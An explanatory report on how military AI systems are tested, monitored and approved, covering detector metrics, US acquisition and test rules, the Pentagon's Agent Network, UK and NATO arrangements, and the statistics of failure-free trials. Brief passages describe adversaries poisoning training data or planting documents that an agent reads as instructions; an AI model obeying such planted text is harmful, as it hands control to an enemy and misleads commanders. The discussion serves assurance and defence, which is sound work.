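# Assurance of military AI: testing, monitoring, assurance cases and the resources they need

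## What it means to assure a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in imagery, sort intelligence reports, plan supply and advise commanders. An authorized official must approve such a system before a unit may rely on it. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Much of that work is testing, but it also includes monitoring systems in service, investigating accidents, and explaining in writing why the evidence supports the decision. The United States has the fullest public record of how its forces do this, and the United Kingdom and NATO offer useful comparisons.

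### What a test score leaves open

In an invented example, a company trains a detector to find vehicles in aerial images from a reconnaissance drone and tests it on 2,000 image tiles. The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 tiles with vehicles and 50 of the 1,000 empty ones. Its recall, the share of real vehicles that it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 900 out of 950, or about 95%. Those are good numbers, and someone now shows them to a commander and asks for signed approval.

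Suppose the drone then flies over desert, where one tile in a hundred holds a vehicle. Out of 100,000 tiles, 1,000 hold vehicles, and the detector still finds 900 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 99,000 empty tiles, which makes 4,950. Precision is now 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%. The detector is the same, but its precision is lower because the desert has far fewer vehicles per tile than the test set had.

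Recall can also mislead. If 850 of the test vehicles stood in the open and 150 under camouflage nets, and the detector found 840 in the open and 60 under nets, overall recall would still be 90%, but recall under nets would be only 40%. An enemy who learned this would hide more vehicles under nets.

So besides the score, the commander needs to know whether an alarm will prompt an analyst to look again or send coordinates to an artillery battery, what terrain and weather the system will be used in, and how well the unit finds vehicles today without the detector. A system that misses one vehicle in ten could greatly help an analyst who would otherwise miss three in ten, but be unacceptable as the only check before a strike. The operating envelope is the set of declared tasks and conditions in which a unit may use the system and for which evidence exists. The residual risk is the danger that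 remains inside the envelope after all the testing and safeguards, and a named authority has to accept it.

### Testing, evaluation, assurance and the fielding decision

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), a review of 240 test practices from published Western military documents, distinguishes between testing, evaluation and the fielding decision. Testing generates data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation is the judgement of that data against stated criteria. Whoever decides whether to field the system weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule, and is usually outside the test organisation.

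Running the detector on the 2,000 tiles is testing. If the requirement is 70% recall under camouflage, concluding that 40% falls short is evaluation. The commander could reasonably decide to field the detector anyway in a theatre where the enemy has no camouflage nets and the analysts are overwhelmed. The detector would still fail the requirement, and keeping the roles separate lets testers report that failure without having to decide whether the need outweighs it.

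Assurance covers more than testing and evaluation, because someone must also show that the results are relevant to the intended use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), uses a definition by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses. Under this definition, a system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. A trustworthy system dependably does its job and avoids doing harm, and the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. An accurate detector can fall short of this definition if tired analysts treat every box it marks as a confirmed target.

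Assurance always depends on who needs it and how the system will be used. Tate names three things that set the level: who must have confidence in the system, how much confidence they need given the stakes, and how much the evidence justifies. The same test results might satisfy an official approving a training aid but not a weapons review board.

*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental test office, treats trust as a state of mind in users and trustworthiness as a property of the system. Crews can therefore trust an untrustworthy aircraft, at least for a while. Air Force crews start out trusting a new aircraft, which the National Academies study credits to the seventy-year record of the service's test community. AI has no such record, so the study prefers to speak of justified confidence,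 which users build gradually.

### Developmental and operational testing

Military testing traditionally has two parts. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and check the system against its specification and contract during design and engineering. In operational testing, typical users try to carry out their mission with the system in realistic conditions.

A developmental test of the detector might measure recall on images that the developer held back from training, and measure it again after engineers have compressed the model to fit the drone's small computer, since compression can change what a model does. An operational test would put the drone, its data link and a squadron's own analysts into an exercise, at night and in bad weather, with people trying to hide from the drone. The testers would record how many vehicles the squadron found, how long that took, and how often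 it reported a tractor as a tank.

The Air Force has tested aircraft in two sequential phases, developmental and then operational. A design that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing returns to the developmental phase. An aircraft that passes both is cleared for fielding. The National Academies study found no such clear line between the phases for AI. Developers retrain a model when conditions change, so a system already in service keeps returning to design. Pomales and Charnetzki therefore urge the Pentagon to treat testing as a process that begins at the start of a system's life cycle, rather than as a single event. The two kinds of test still serve different purposes, even if they alternate every few weeks.

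### Agent Network

The detector takes an image and marks the vehicles in it. An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as database searches and often a memory of its earlier work. The Pentagon is building such a system for targeting, called Agent Network, which it unveiled on 25 June 2026, as the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the official announcement from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Three regional commands take part, covering the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The named contractors are Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating AI, and Palantir, whose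 software underpins the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and control.

The Department of War promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during the system's development and as units adopt it, to ensure that it supports their missions and respects American legal and ethical obligations. The commitment to a process is reasonably clear, but the announcement gives no criteria, no operating envelope and no name for whoever will judge the results. A press release may not be the place for those details, but without them an outsider cannot tell what result would count as a failure.

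The department also stated that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This removes the danger of autonomous targeting, but a commander still chooses among options that the agent has prepared from sources it has picked. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent which decides where to look has already taken over part of the decision, because its choice of sources determines what information the commander has. If the agent never opens the database that lists a building as a clinic, the option it presents will not include that fact, and human approval does little to correct the omission. Assurance of such an agent therefore has to cover the information it leaves out.

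Agents may also be hard to track once they are in service. A Pentagon intelligence security official who was not directly involved in the programme told Defense One that there was great enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). The official called tracking how every agent performs a major challenge and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

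The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is in charge of Agent Network, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. According to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, the new name follows a presidential order on terminology and marks no technical milestone, and the office's head promised that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. Vincent also found that the office's website now lists only two officials, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System. The department may well have named an owner for each system's residual risk, but the public has no way to check.

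### Three levels at which to examine a system

Richard and colleagues divide a system like Agent Network into three nested levels. The model is the trained AI that interprets, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model together with its memory, its tools and the control loop that runs them. The deployed system consists of the agents and human operators, within the organisation that uses it.

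To test the model, testers might give it a hundred intercepted messages to summarise and compare its summaries with those of experienced analysts. Developers cannot yet work out a frontier model's reasoning from its internal workings, so they mostly observe how it responds to chosen inputs, and some failures appear only after release.

The agent can go wrong even when the model does well on such tests, because each step supplies the input for the next. If a task had 50 independent steps and the agent got each one right 99% of the time, it would get the whole task right only about 60% of the time. In practice, the steps affect each other. An agent may notice and correct an early mistake, or it may base all its later work on it, so testers have to look at whole chains of steps. An agent with memory also changes as it works, so it is no longer quite the agent that the testers examined, even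 if nobody has changed its software.

At the level of the deployed system, results also depend on the people who use it. Over the desert, the detector gives its users five or six false alarms for every real vehicle. Some analysts will check each one carefully, while others will start to click them away. A commander cannot learn from measurements of the model which will happen. When many agents are at work, the pace also rises, and a mistake can reach the commander's picture of the battle before anyone has time to catch it. Good results at one level therefore justify moving on to the next, but the system still has to be tested there.

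The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (December 2024), which governs operational testing of AI, takes a similar approach. It provides for tests of the model alone and requires tests of the model within the larger system, including its human-machine team. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it fits the detector well. But it excludes generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, until test procedures mature. If Agent Network runs on large language models, as most current agents do, this version of the manual does not apply to it. The Pentagon can still test the agents, and has promised to, but its testers would need procedures from another source.

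### Why learned systems are harder to assure

Nobody tests conventional weapons software on every possible input either, but the engineer who programs an artillery computer works from physics, so a tester can calculate where the shell should land. No one can write an equivalent rule for which arrangements of pixels show a truck, so the detector learns its rule from examples, which stand in for the missing specification. Correct output is even harder to specify for the agent, because several different sets of options may all be good. Richard and colleagues note that an agent may reorder its priorities because new intelligence has come in or because it has misread the commander's intent, and that the two can look the same to an observer.

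The lack of a specification matters more because a learned system's performance can change abruptly as conditions change. Engineers know that an aircraft's handling can change abruptly near the speed of sound, so they test there with special care. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out that in most cases no theory predicts where such changes will occur in a learned model. Regions of bad performance may be scattered throughout the conditions of use, not only at the edges. Standard test designs measure performance at selected points and assume that it varies gradually between them. The guidebook warns that these designs tend to overstate how predictable a learned system is. It recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from the average, partly by red teaming, in which people or programs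 try to make the system fail.

Learned systems also depend on their training data. A detector trained on summer photographs of Europe may not work over snow. Test data can also mislead testers if the developer has seen it. The Department of Defense manual therefore calls for an independent test set that shares no items with the training data and that testers never show to the developer.

Every retrained model is to some extent a new system, so earlier test results may no longer describe it. According to the National Academies study, AI capable of lethal effects should undergo a new operational test before each substantive update is fielded, possibly a short one in simulation. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with delivering new versions quickly.

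Finally, adversaries adapt. An enemy can paint patterns on a vehicle that fool an image model but not a human observer, or corrupt the data used to train the model's next version. An enemy may also be able to give orders to an agent by planting a document in a database it reads, because a language model may treat retrieved text as an instruction.

### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence addresses all these difficulties. Statistical theory shows how much a given number of successful trials can prove about the failure rate, and therefore which promises no test programme could support. Laboratory tests of models and agents are a cheap, repeatable way to find faults and compare versions. Trials with operators show whether a crew does its job better with the system than without it. Once a unit has the system, monitoring can reveal drift, a change in inputs or behaviour that makes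 earlier results less reliable. Accident investigations reconstruct how approved systems failed and which assumptions were wrong. Audits check whether an organisation carried out the testing it promised. An assurance case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptable for its stated use, though specialists disagree about how far an official should rely on one.

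## Who tests, who approves and what the rules require

No single American office approves military AI. A programme office buys the system, several organisations test it, and different officials approve its network security, its release and its use. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes an imaginary but realistic system that helps illustrate the process. The system combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals into targeting recommendations, and a human operator makes the final decision. It runs on computers close to the front, where connections are poor. The example here assumes that the Army buys it.

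### From contract to use

The programme manager and lead engineer first plan the purchase with specialists in testing, cybersecurity and contracting. The Pentagon directs programmes like this one to use the software acquisition pathway, a purchasing route for systems that are mostly software. During the planning phase, the programme office writes separate strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. A senior official called the decision authority approves each move to the next phase and accepts the programme's risks. The contractor then delivers software in short cycles, starting with a basic version that soldiers can try.

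The contractor and the programme office's own engineers do most of the developmental testing. The Pentagon's developmental test office, part of its research and engineering organisation, writes guidance and advises programmes but does not usually run the tests. A programme manager has a budget and a schedule to keep, which is a good reason to have someone else test the system as well.

An authorising official must accept the cybersecurity risk and grant an authorisation to operate before the software can run on a military network. A system can have this authorisation and still recommend the wrong targets.

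The Army Test and Evaluation Command is responsible for the Army's operational testing and does not answer to the programme office. The other services have equivalent commands. The operational test office is above the service commands, and its director reports to the secretary of defence. By law, a major defence programme cannot begin operational testing until the director has approved the test plan, and it cannot enter full-rate production until the testing is complete and the director has reported on it to the secretary and Congress.

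The Army's targeting system might be exempt from that requirement. Programmes on the software pathway do not count as major defence programmes, whatever they cost. The operational test office can still oversee one if its director chooses to and it has enough staff, but the Pentagon has cut its staff.

After testing, the decision authority decides whether to release the system, and a commander decides what a unit may use it for. The commander may be the only person in the chain who knows both the terrain and the enemy, but usually has the least time to read the test report.

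The central AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office, has no general power to approve the Army's system. It publishes test guidance for others and is in effect the programme office for the systems it runs itself, including Agent Network and the Maven Smart System. The office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence until 14 August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the office's predecessor, thought the move would give the force the impression that AI was not a priority. Supporters expected closer ties between laboratories and units in the field.

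A testing office's independence matters more for assurance than its rank. One under secretary now supervises both the office that fields the Pentagon's flagship AI systems and the office that advises on their developmental testing. The operational test office is the main Pentagon-level check outside that chain of command.

### Law, policy and guidance

A test requirement's legal status determines who can remove it. Congress can change a law, and a law may also let the secretary grant exceptions. Pentagon leaders can change or waive their own policy without a vote in Congress. A programme manager can depart from guidance and may only have to explain why.

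| Requirement | Status | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test of major programmes before full-rate production | Law | Congress |
| Assessment of major AI systems under section 1533 | Law | Congress |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 | Policy | Pentagon leaders |
| Software pathway plans under Instruction 5000.87 | Policy | Pentagon leaders |
| General test rules in Instruction 5000.89 | Policy | Pentagon leaders |
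| Operational testing of AI under Manual 5000.101 | Policy | Pentagon leaders |
| Developmental test guidebook and the central AI office's test guidance | Guidance | The programme office |

Most rules written specifically for AI are policy or guidance. The laws on operational testing are older, and how they apply depends on the size of a programme, which is a poor measure of how dangerous a piece of software is.

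Lugo and Davis examined how much the rules would help the imaginary programme office. They traced the targeting system through the planning phase alongside a conventional flight-planning program, to separate problems peculiar to AI from vagueness that affects all software. For data, test design, cybersecurity, upkeep and human oversight, they judged whether the rules gave direct instructions, relevant but vague ones, or none.

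The rules consistently supported modular development and general cybersecurity. They gave little or no guidance on governing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it and managing drift. For example, existing policy would help the office protect sensitive images and negotiate the right to reuse them, but it sets no thresholds for label quality and does not specify which data the contractor must hand over for later retraining. An office could therefore follow every rule and discover years later that it cannot retrain its model. Supplementary documents fill some of these gaps, but each office has to find them and decide how they apply. Lugo and Davis recommend adding a branch for AI to the existing pathway instead of creating a new one.

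Their study is based on two researchers' reading of documents, and a good programme office may well handle these matters without being told to. The rules are also old by the standards of the technology. As of November 2025, the software pathway instruction dated from October 2020 and the general test instruction from November 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. The department has since added guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*), but it is about using AI to develop software, not about testing systems that contain AI.

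### Autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The reviewers must see evidence of realistic testing. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review for urgent military need.

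The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that the association says has never been clearly defined. The legal research group LawAI lists a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 defence act.

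The Army's targeting system would not need this senior review, because it recommends targets and a person chooses among them. Agent Network appears not to need it for the same reason. Leaving every strike decision to commanders therefore also means the system needs fewer approvals. This distinction made sense when the main worry was a weapon firing on its own, but less so for software that prepares the commander's options.

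### The assessment that Congress ordered

Congress tried to fill part of the gap through the annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The fiscal 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, reproduced in the legislation archive ETO AGORA (2025), requires the secretary of defence to set up a cross-functional team, led by the head of the central AI office, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models across the department. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation and security requirements, and the depth of an assessment should depend on the risk of the use.

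Under the section, the secretary had to establish the team by 1 June 2026 and must name organisations to lead on particular uses of AI by 1 January 2027. The team must finish the framework by 1 June 2027, and the department must complete its assessment of all major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

There appears to be no public confirmation that the team was in place by June 2026. The department may have met the deadline without announcing it, since the act requires only that it brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each step. The other three deadlines have not yet passed.

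Even if the department meets every requirement of section 1533, the assessments have limits. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military or departmental functions, and is linked to an information system whose compromise would cause serious harm, so a targeting model used by 40 analysts would not qualify. The assessment team must include technology, acquisition and research officials but not the operational test office, though the secretary may add it. Section 1533 also sets no consequence for a system that does badly, so the department does not have to withdraw it.

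Other parts of the act support testing indirectly. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a task force to build sandboxes, isolated computing environments for AI experiments. It also describes a ban on eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests, unless the secretary first submits a certification to Congress.

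### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies have separate rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 6602 of the act requires their chief information and AI officers to find commonly used AI systems that other agencies could reuse. This could save much duplicated work, but evidence that a system works for one agency may not apply to another agency's use of it. A translation tool that does well on diplomatic cables may do badly on soldiers' radio slang.

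Section 6603 deals more directly with testing. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another designated official, to set test standards in proportion to risk, including benchmarks for common uses such as translation and object detection. The chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test models before buying them. Intelligence AI policies must apply as far as possible to public models that agencies host on classified networks, so a commercial chatbot is not exempt just because it is a standard product. The section sets no deadline for these requirements. Some agencies, such as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, belong to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community and may have to satisfy two frameworks.

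In October 2024 the Biden administration issued an earlier framework for AI in national security, which required agencies to assess high-impact uses, test them in realistic conditions and monitor them afterwards. It is unclear whether the framework is still in force. It was executive policy, so a later administration could replace it without Congress, whereas sections 6602 and 6603 remain in force until Congress changes them.

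### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026) set out its priorities in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. The memorandum's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment, which presumably means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend. The strategy launched seven priority projects, including Agent Network, and gave each six months to show something to its first users. The department unveiled Agent Network two weeks before that deadline.

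The strategy also requires the central AI office to arrange for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly under the research and engineering chief and can waive requirements that are not in statute. That authority appears to cover every requirement marked as policy in the table above.

The memorandum's passage on "blockers" mentions test and evaluation together with data sharing, contracting and hiring. This could mean that the department wants to remove obstacles that slow testing down, or that it regards testing as one of the obstacles. The sentence's closing reference to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding" favours the second reading.

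A serious argument for this is that commanders already make mistakes without the new system. For example, a unit's analysts might face 100 vehicles a month and miss 30 on their own, but only 10 with the vehicle detector from the first section. Six months of testing before delivery would then mean 120 more missed vehicles, some of which may later be used to kill people. An accident with a new system leads to an investigation, but nobody investigates the deaths that an earlier delivery would have prevented, so officials have an incentive to be too cautious.

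AI also changes quickly. By the time testers finish a year-long study of one model, its developer may have released several better ones, leaving the report out of date. Some evidence can be gathered only in the field, because testers cannot fully imitate an enemy who is trying to win. The Department of War wants to put systems in operators' hands, collect feedback within days and send out corrections faster than an adversary can adapt. Parts of the strategy would also help testers, such as better access to data and more investment in simulation.

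The calculation about missed vehicles used the detector's overall recall of 90%, but its recall under camouflage nets was 40%. If the enemy hides every vehicle under nets, analysts who come to rely on the detector will miss 60 a month instead of 30, or 180 more over six months of hasty fielding. Whether delay or haste is more dangerous depends on how the system performs in the conditions of use, which the test was meant to measure.

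Supporters could point out that the unit would notice and report some failures within days. Analysts will complain about false alarms, for example, because each one wastes their time. But if nobody finds a vehicle, nobody will complain, and the unit may never learn that it was there. Quick feedback works best for errors that users can see, such as a badly formatted supply report, and worst for omissions that nobody notices.

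The choice of metrics could make this worse. The strategy calls for measuring deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, and future funding will depend mainly on usage and impact. Impact could include accuracy if someone measures it carefully, but usage is much easier to count, and many people may use a tool that confidently gives wrong answers.

A sensible compromise would be to base the speed of fielding on how much harm a mistake could do. An assistant that drafts travel paperwork can be fielded within 30 days, since a person can correct its mistakes afterwards. A targeting system could go first to a few trained crews for a narrow task, with analysts still searching for targets independently and counting what the system misses. That would be quick and would still produce evidence. The strategy allows this approach but does not require it. It also does not require the Barrier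 Removal Board to publish its waivers or to name who accepts the added risk.

Both sets of demands apply to a programme manager at once. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) discusses the strategy's 30-day requirement alongside the fiscal 2026 act's binding rules on cybersecurity, assessment teams and sandboxes. The rollout of new models under the strategy began in January 2026, but the framework for assessing them is not due until June 2027.

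### The fiscal 2027 bill

Congress is now deciding how much of this to write into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 16 June 2026, and the House passed a bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed. The bill was not yet law.

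A House subcommittee draft from May contained a framework for rapid model deployment. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would make the strategy's 30-day target a statutory objective. The central AI office would standardise how it brings in new models, test their security, reuse earlier authorisations where it can, and keep a register of versions and performance. The framework would cover only shared platforms that serve many parts of the department, so it would not apply to the Army's targeting system.

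The draft would preserve all applicable test requirements, but the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI currently excludes generative models, which are mostly what the framework would deliver. The testing that the draft spells out is for security, and a model that resists every attempt to hack it could still summarise intelligence badly.

Another section of the same draft would give the department a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policy. The new rules would extend to AI that recommends targets or materially influences decisions about force, which would include systems like Agent Network. They would have to include risk-proportionate testing, periodic review of approved systems, and procedures for fielding a system rapidly after a material change to its software, model or data. The draft would not require the department to suspend anything in the meantime.

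The Senate committee's June version went further on independent testing. According to the Arms Control Association, it would have written the directive's review process into law and made the operational test office responsible for checking that covered systems work as expected against adaptive enemies. It would also have required systems to have fail-safe mechanisms, a way for operators to intervene and records of how they selected targets. The same committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, and its Republican majority accepted text that came largely from Democratic senators.

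Neither draft is final, and negotiators may have changed or dropped these provisions. The contents list of the December House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), does include sections on the operational test office's deputy directors and annual reports, regional test hubs and an alternative test pathway for selected programmes.

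Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that a bipartisan Senate proposal from October, separate from the main defence bill, would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors whose models the Pentagon already uses. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), urged Congress to put stronger protections for safety, ethics and legal compliance into the main bill.

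### The United Kingdom and NATO

Britain has no close counterpart to the American operational test office, which must by law report to Congress. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, instead requires each main defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams and their contractors gather most of the evidence, with help from the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and the company QinetiQ operates many of the test ranges under a long-term contract. The Defence Safety Authority regulates safety independently of the commands that use the equipment. Senior officers called duty holders are personally accountable for risks to life and rely on safety cases to show that those risks are acceptable. The British arrangement makes it easier than the American one to find the person who accepted a risk, but it produces fewer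 independent test reports for outsiders to read.

NATO owns relatively few systems, and its members test and approve their own. The alliance's 2024 AI strategy called for a shared testing network drawing on the test centres of DIANA, its innovation accelerator. NATO's Data and AI Review Board works on standards for responsible use. NATO also buys some AI for its own headquarters, including a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. American test results could help with that purchase, but an American trial may not have covered how staff officers from 32 countries would use the software, with different data and under different national rules.

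## What testing can prove in principle

The best result a tester can hope for is a long run of trials without a failure. How much such a run proves depends partly on arithmetic, so a tester can rule out some promises about a system before anyone has built it.

### A run without failures

In another invented example, an air force is buying a missile-warning system for its helicopters. A learned model detects the plume of an approaching missile in infrared images. The air force requires the system to miss fewer than 1 missile in 1,000. The testers cannot fire thousands of real missiles at helicopters, so they use a lamp that imitates a plume. They switch the lamp on n times, and the system raises the alarm every time.

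Let p be the chance of a miss on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)^n. A system that really misses 1 plume in 1,000 gets through 100 trials without a miss about 90% of the time, so 100 clean trials hardly distinguish it from a perfect one. To find a more demanding test, the testers set (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

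Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is below 0.001 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, using the formula n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study of autonomous cars for the research organisation RAND, uses the same formula. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, n failure-free trials put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. A claim of 1 in 100 takes about 300 failure-free trials, and a claim of 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

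The 95% describes how reliably the test rejects inadequate systems. A system that misses at least 1 plume in 1,000 has at most a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a miss. The probability that a system which has passed is good enough need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before the test.

Even a good system will often fail this test. One that misses 1 plume in 3,000, three times better than the requirement, will still miss at least once in 2,995 trials about 63% of the time. The testers can plan to tolerate one miss, but they then need about 4,740 trials to establish the same bound. If the engineers repair the fault instead, they have a new system. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that the only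 apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is another long run without a failure.

### When trials are not independent

The air force would probably fly 100 sorties and switch on the lamp 30 times in each, rather than arrange 3,000 separate encounters. Within a sortie, the sun, the haze, the terrain and the camera's temperature stay much the same, so a system that detects the plume on the first pass will probably detect it on the thirtieth. The later passes add some information, but less than a new sortie would.

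Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between trials in the same group. With 30 trials per sortie and a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 3,000 trials are therefore equivalent to about 3,000/3.9 ≈ 770 independent trials. With that many, the air force can rule out only a miss rate above about 3/770, or 4 in 1,000, instead of the 1 in 1,000 it wanted.

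At this correlation, 100 sorties never count as more than 1,000 independent trials, however many passes each includes, so adding passes cannot bring the bound below 0.3%. Flying 600 short sorties with 5 passes each would use the same 3,000 trials and lower the bound to 0.14%. But a sortie costs far more than an extra pass, so a test manager with a fixed budget has an incentive to fly fewer, longer sorties.

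These figures are approximate, because statisticians devised the design effect for estimating averages, not for runs without failures. A bigger problem is that testers cannot estimate r from a clean run, because every outcome is the same. They have to take it from earlier tests or make an educated guess, and the bound depends on the value they choose. If r is 0.3, the 3,000 trials count as about 310 and the bound is about 1%.

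### Very rare failures

Some systems need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test flight software as a black box, by running it and checking its outputs without examining its internal structure. If the chance of failure on a 10-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

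Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. They used data from an earlier experiment with six programs. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns, at much lower levels of reliability, in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time in testing grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so those that remain cause failures only rarely, and removing one improves reliability only slightly.

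They also asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should expect after watching it run for t hours without failing. That observer should give it an even chance of lasting another t hours, so a program that has run for a thousand hours gets an even chance of lasting a thousand more. An observer could start with a more favourable opinion, perhaps because the developer has a good record. But to expect a million hours after a test of one thousand, the observer would essentially have had to expect a million before the test began.

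Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a death rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. If the fleet did have some fatal crashes, showing that it was 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release.

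Waymo, a robotaxi company, had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. It has put its pace at over 4 million miles a week, roughly ten times that of RAND's imaginary fleet. The company reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 50, a gap much too large to be luck. IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by insurers, did an outside count. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

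Conclusions about deaths are harder to reach. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have been expected to have between two and three deaths over 220 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would not quite have reached 95% confidence. Showing a 20% improvement would take more than 50 years at the company's stated pace.

Kalra and Paddock were right about testing before release, since Waymo gathered this evidence by running a service. A taxi company also gets thousands of trials in exactly the conditions that matter from an ordinary working day. An air force doesn't, because its helicopters may go years without facing a real missile.

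Most military systems do not have to meet the standards of civil flight software. Littlewood and Strigini observe that armed forces often accept more risk from faults in exchange for better protection from the enemy. Testers can establish a failure rate of 1 in 100, and often 1 in 1,000, with an ordinary budget. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and the evidence that people can collect about it.

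Faster computers have moved that limit. By 2011 engineers could simulate very long tests at low cost, but Littlewood and Strigini noted that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the oracle, which is whatever decides if an answer is correct. Butler and Finelli's figures illustrate this. If a program makes one decision a day and a computer can test a decision in a tenth of a second, testers could in theory demonstrate the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 months, using roughly 400 million test cases. If the program wrote military plans and an officer needed ten minutes to judge each one, judging them all would take about 8,000 years.

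### Conditions the test did not sample

Waymo's record also covers only pre-mapped urban roads, as analysts have pointed out (Quartz, 2026). Although it is good evidence about driving on those roads, it is weak evidence about driving in very different conditions, such as on a farm track in a blizzard.

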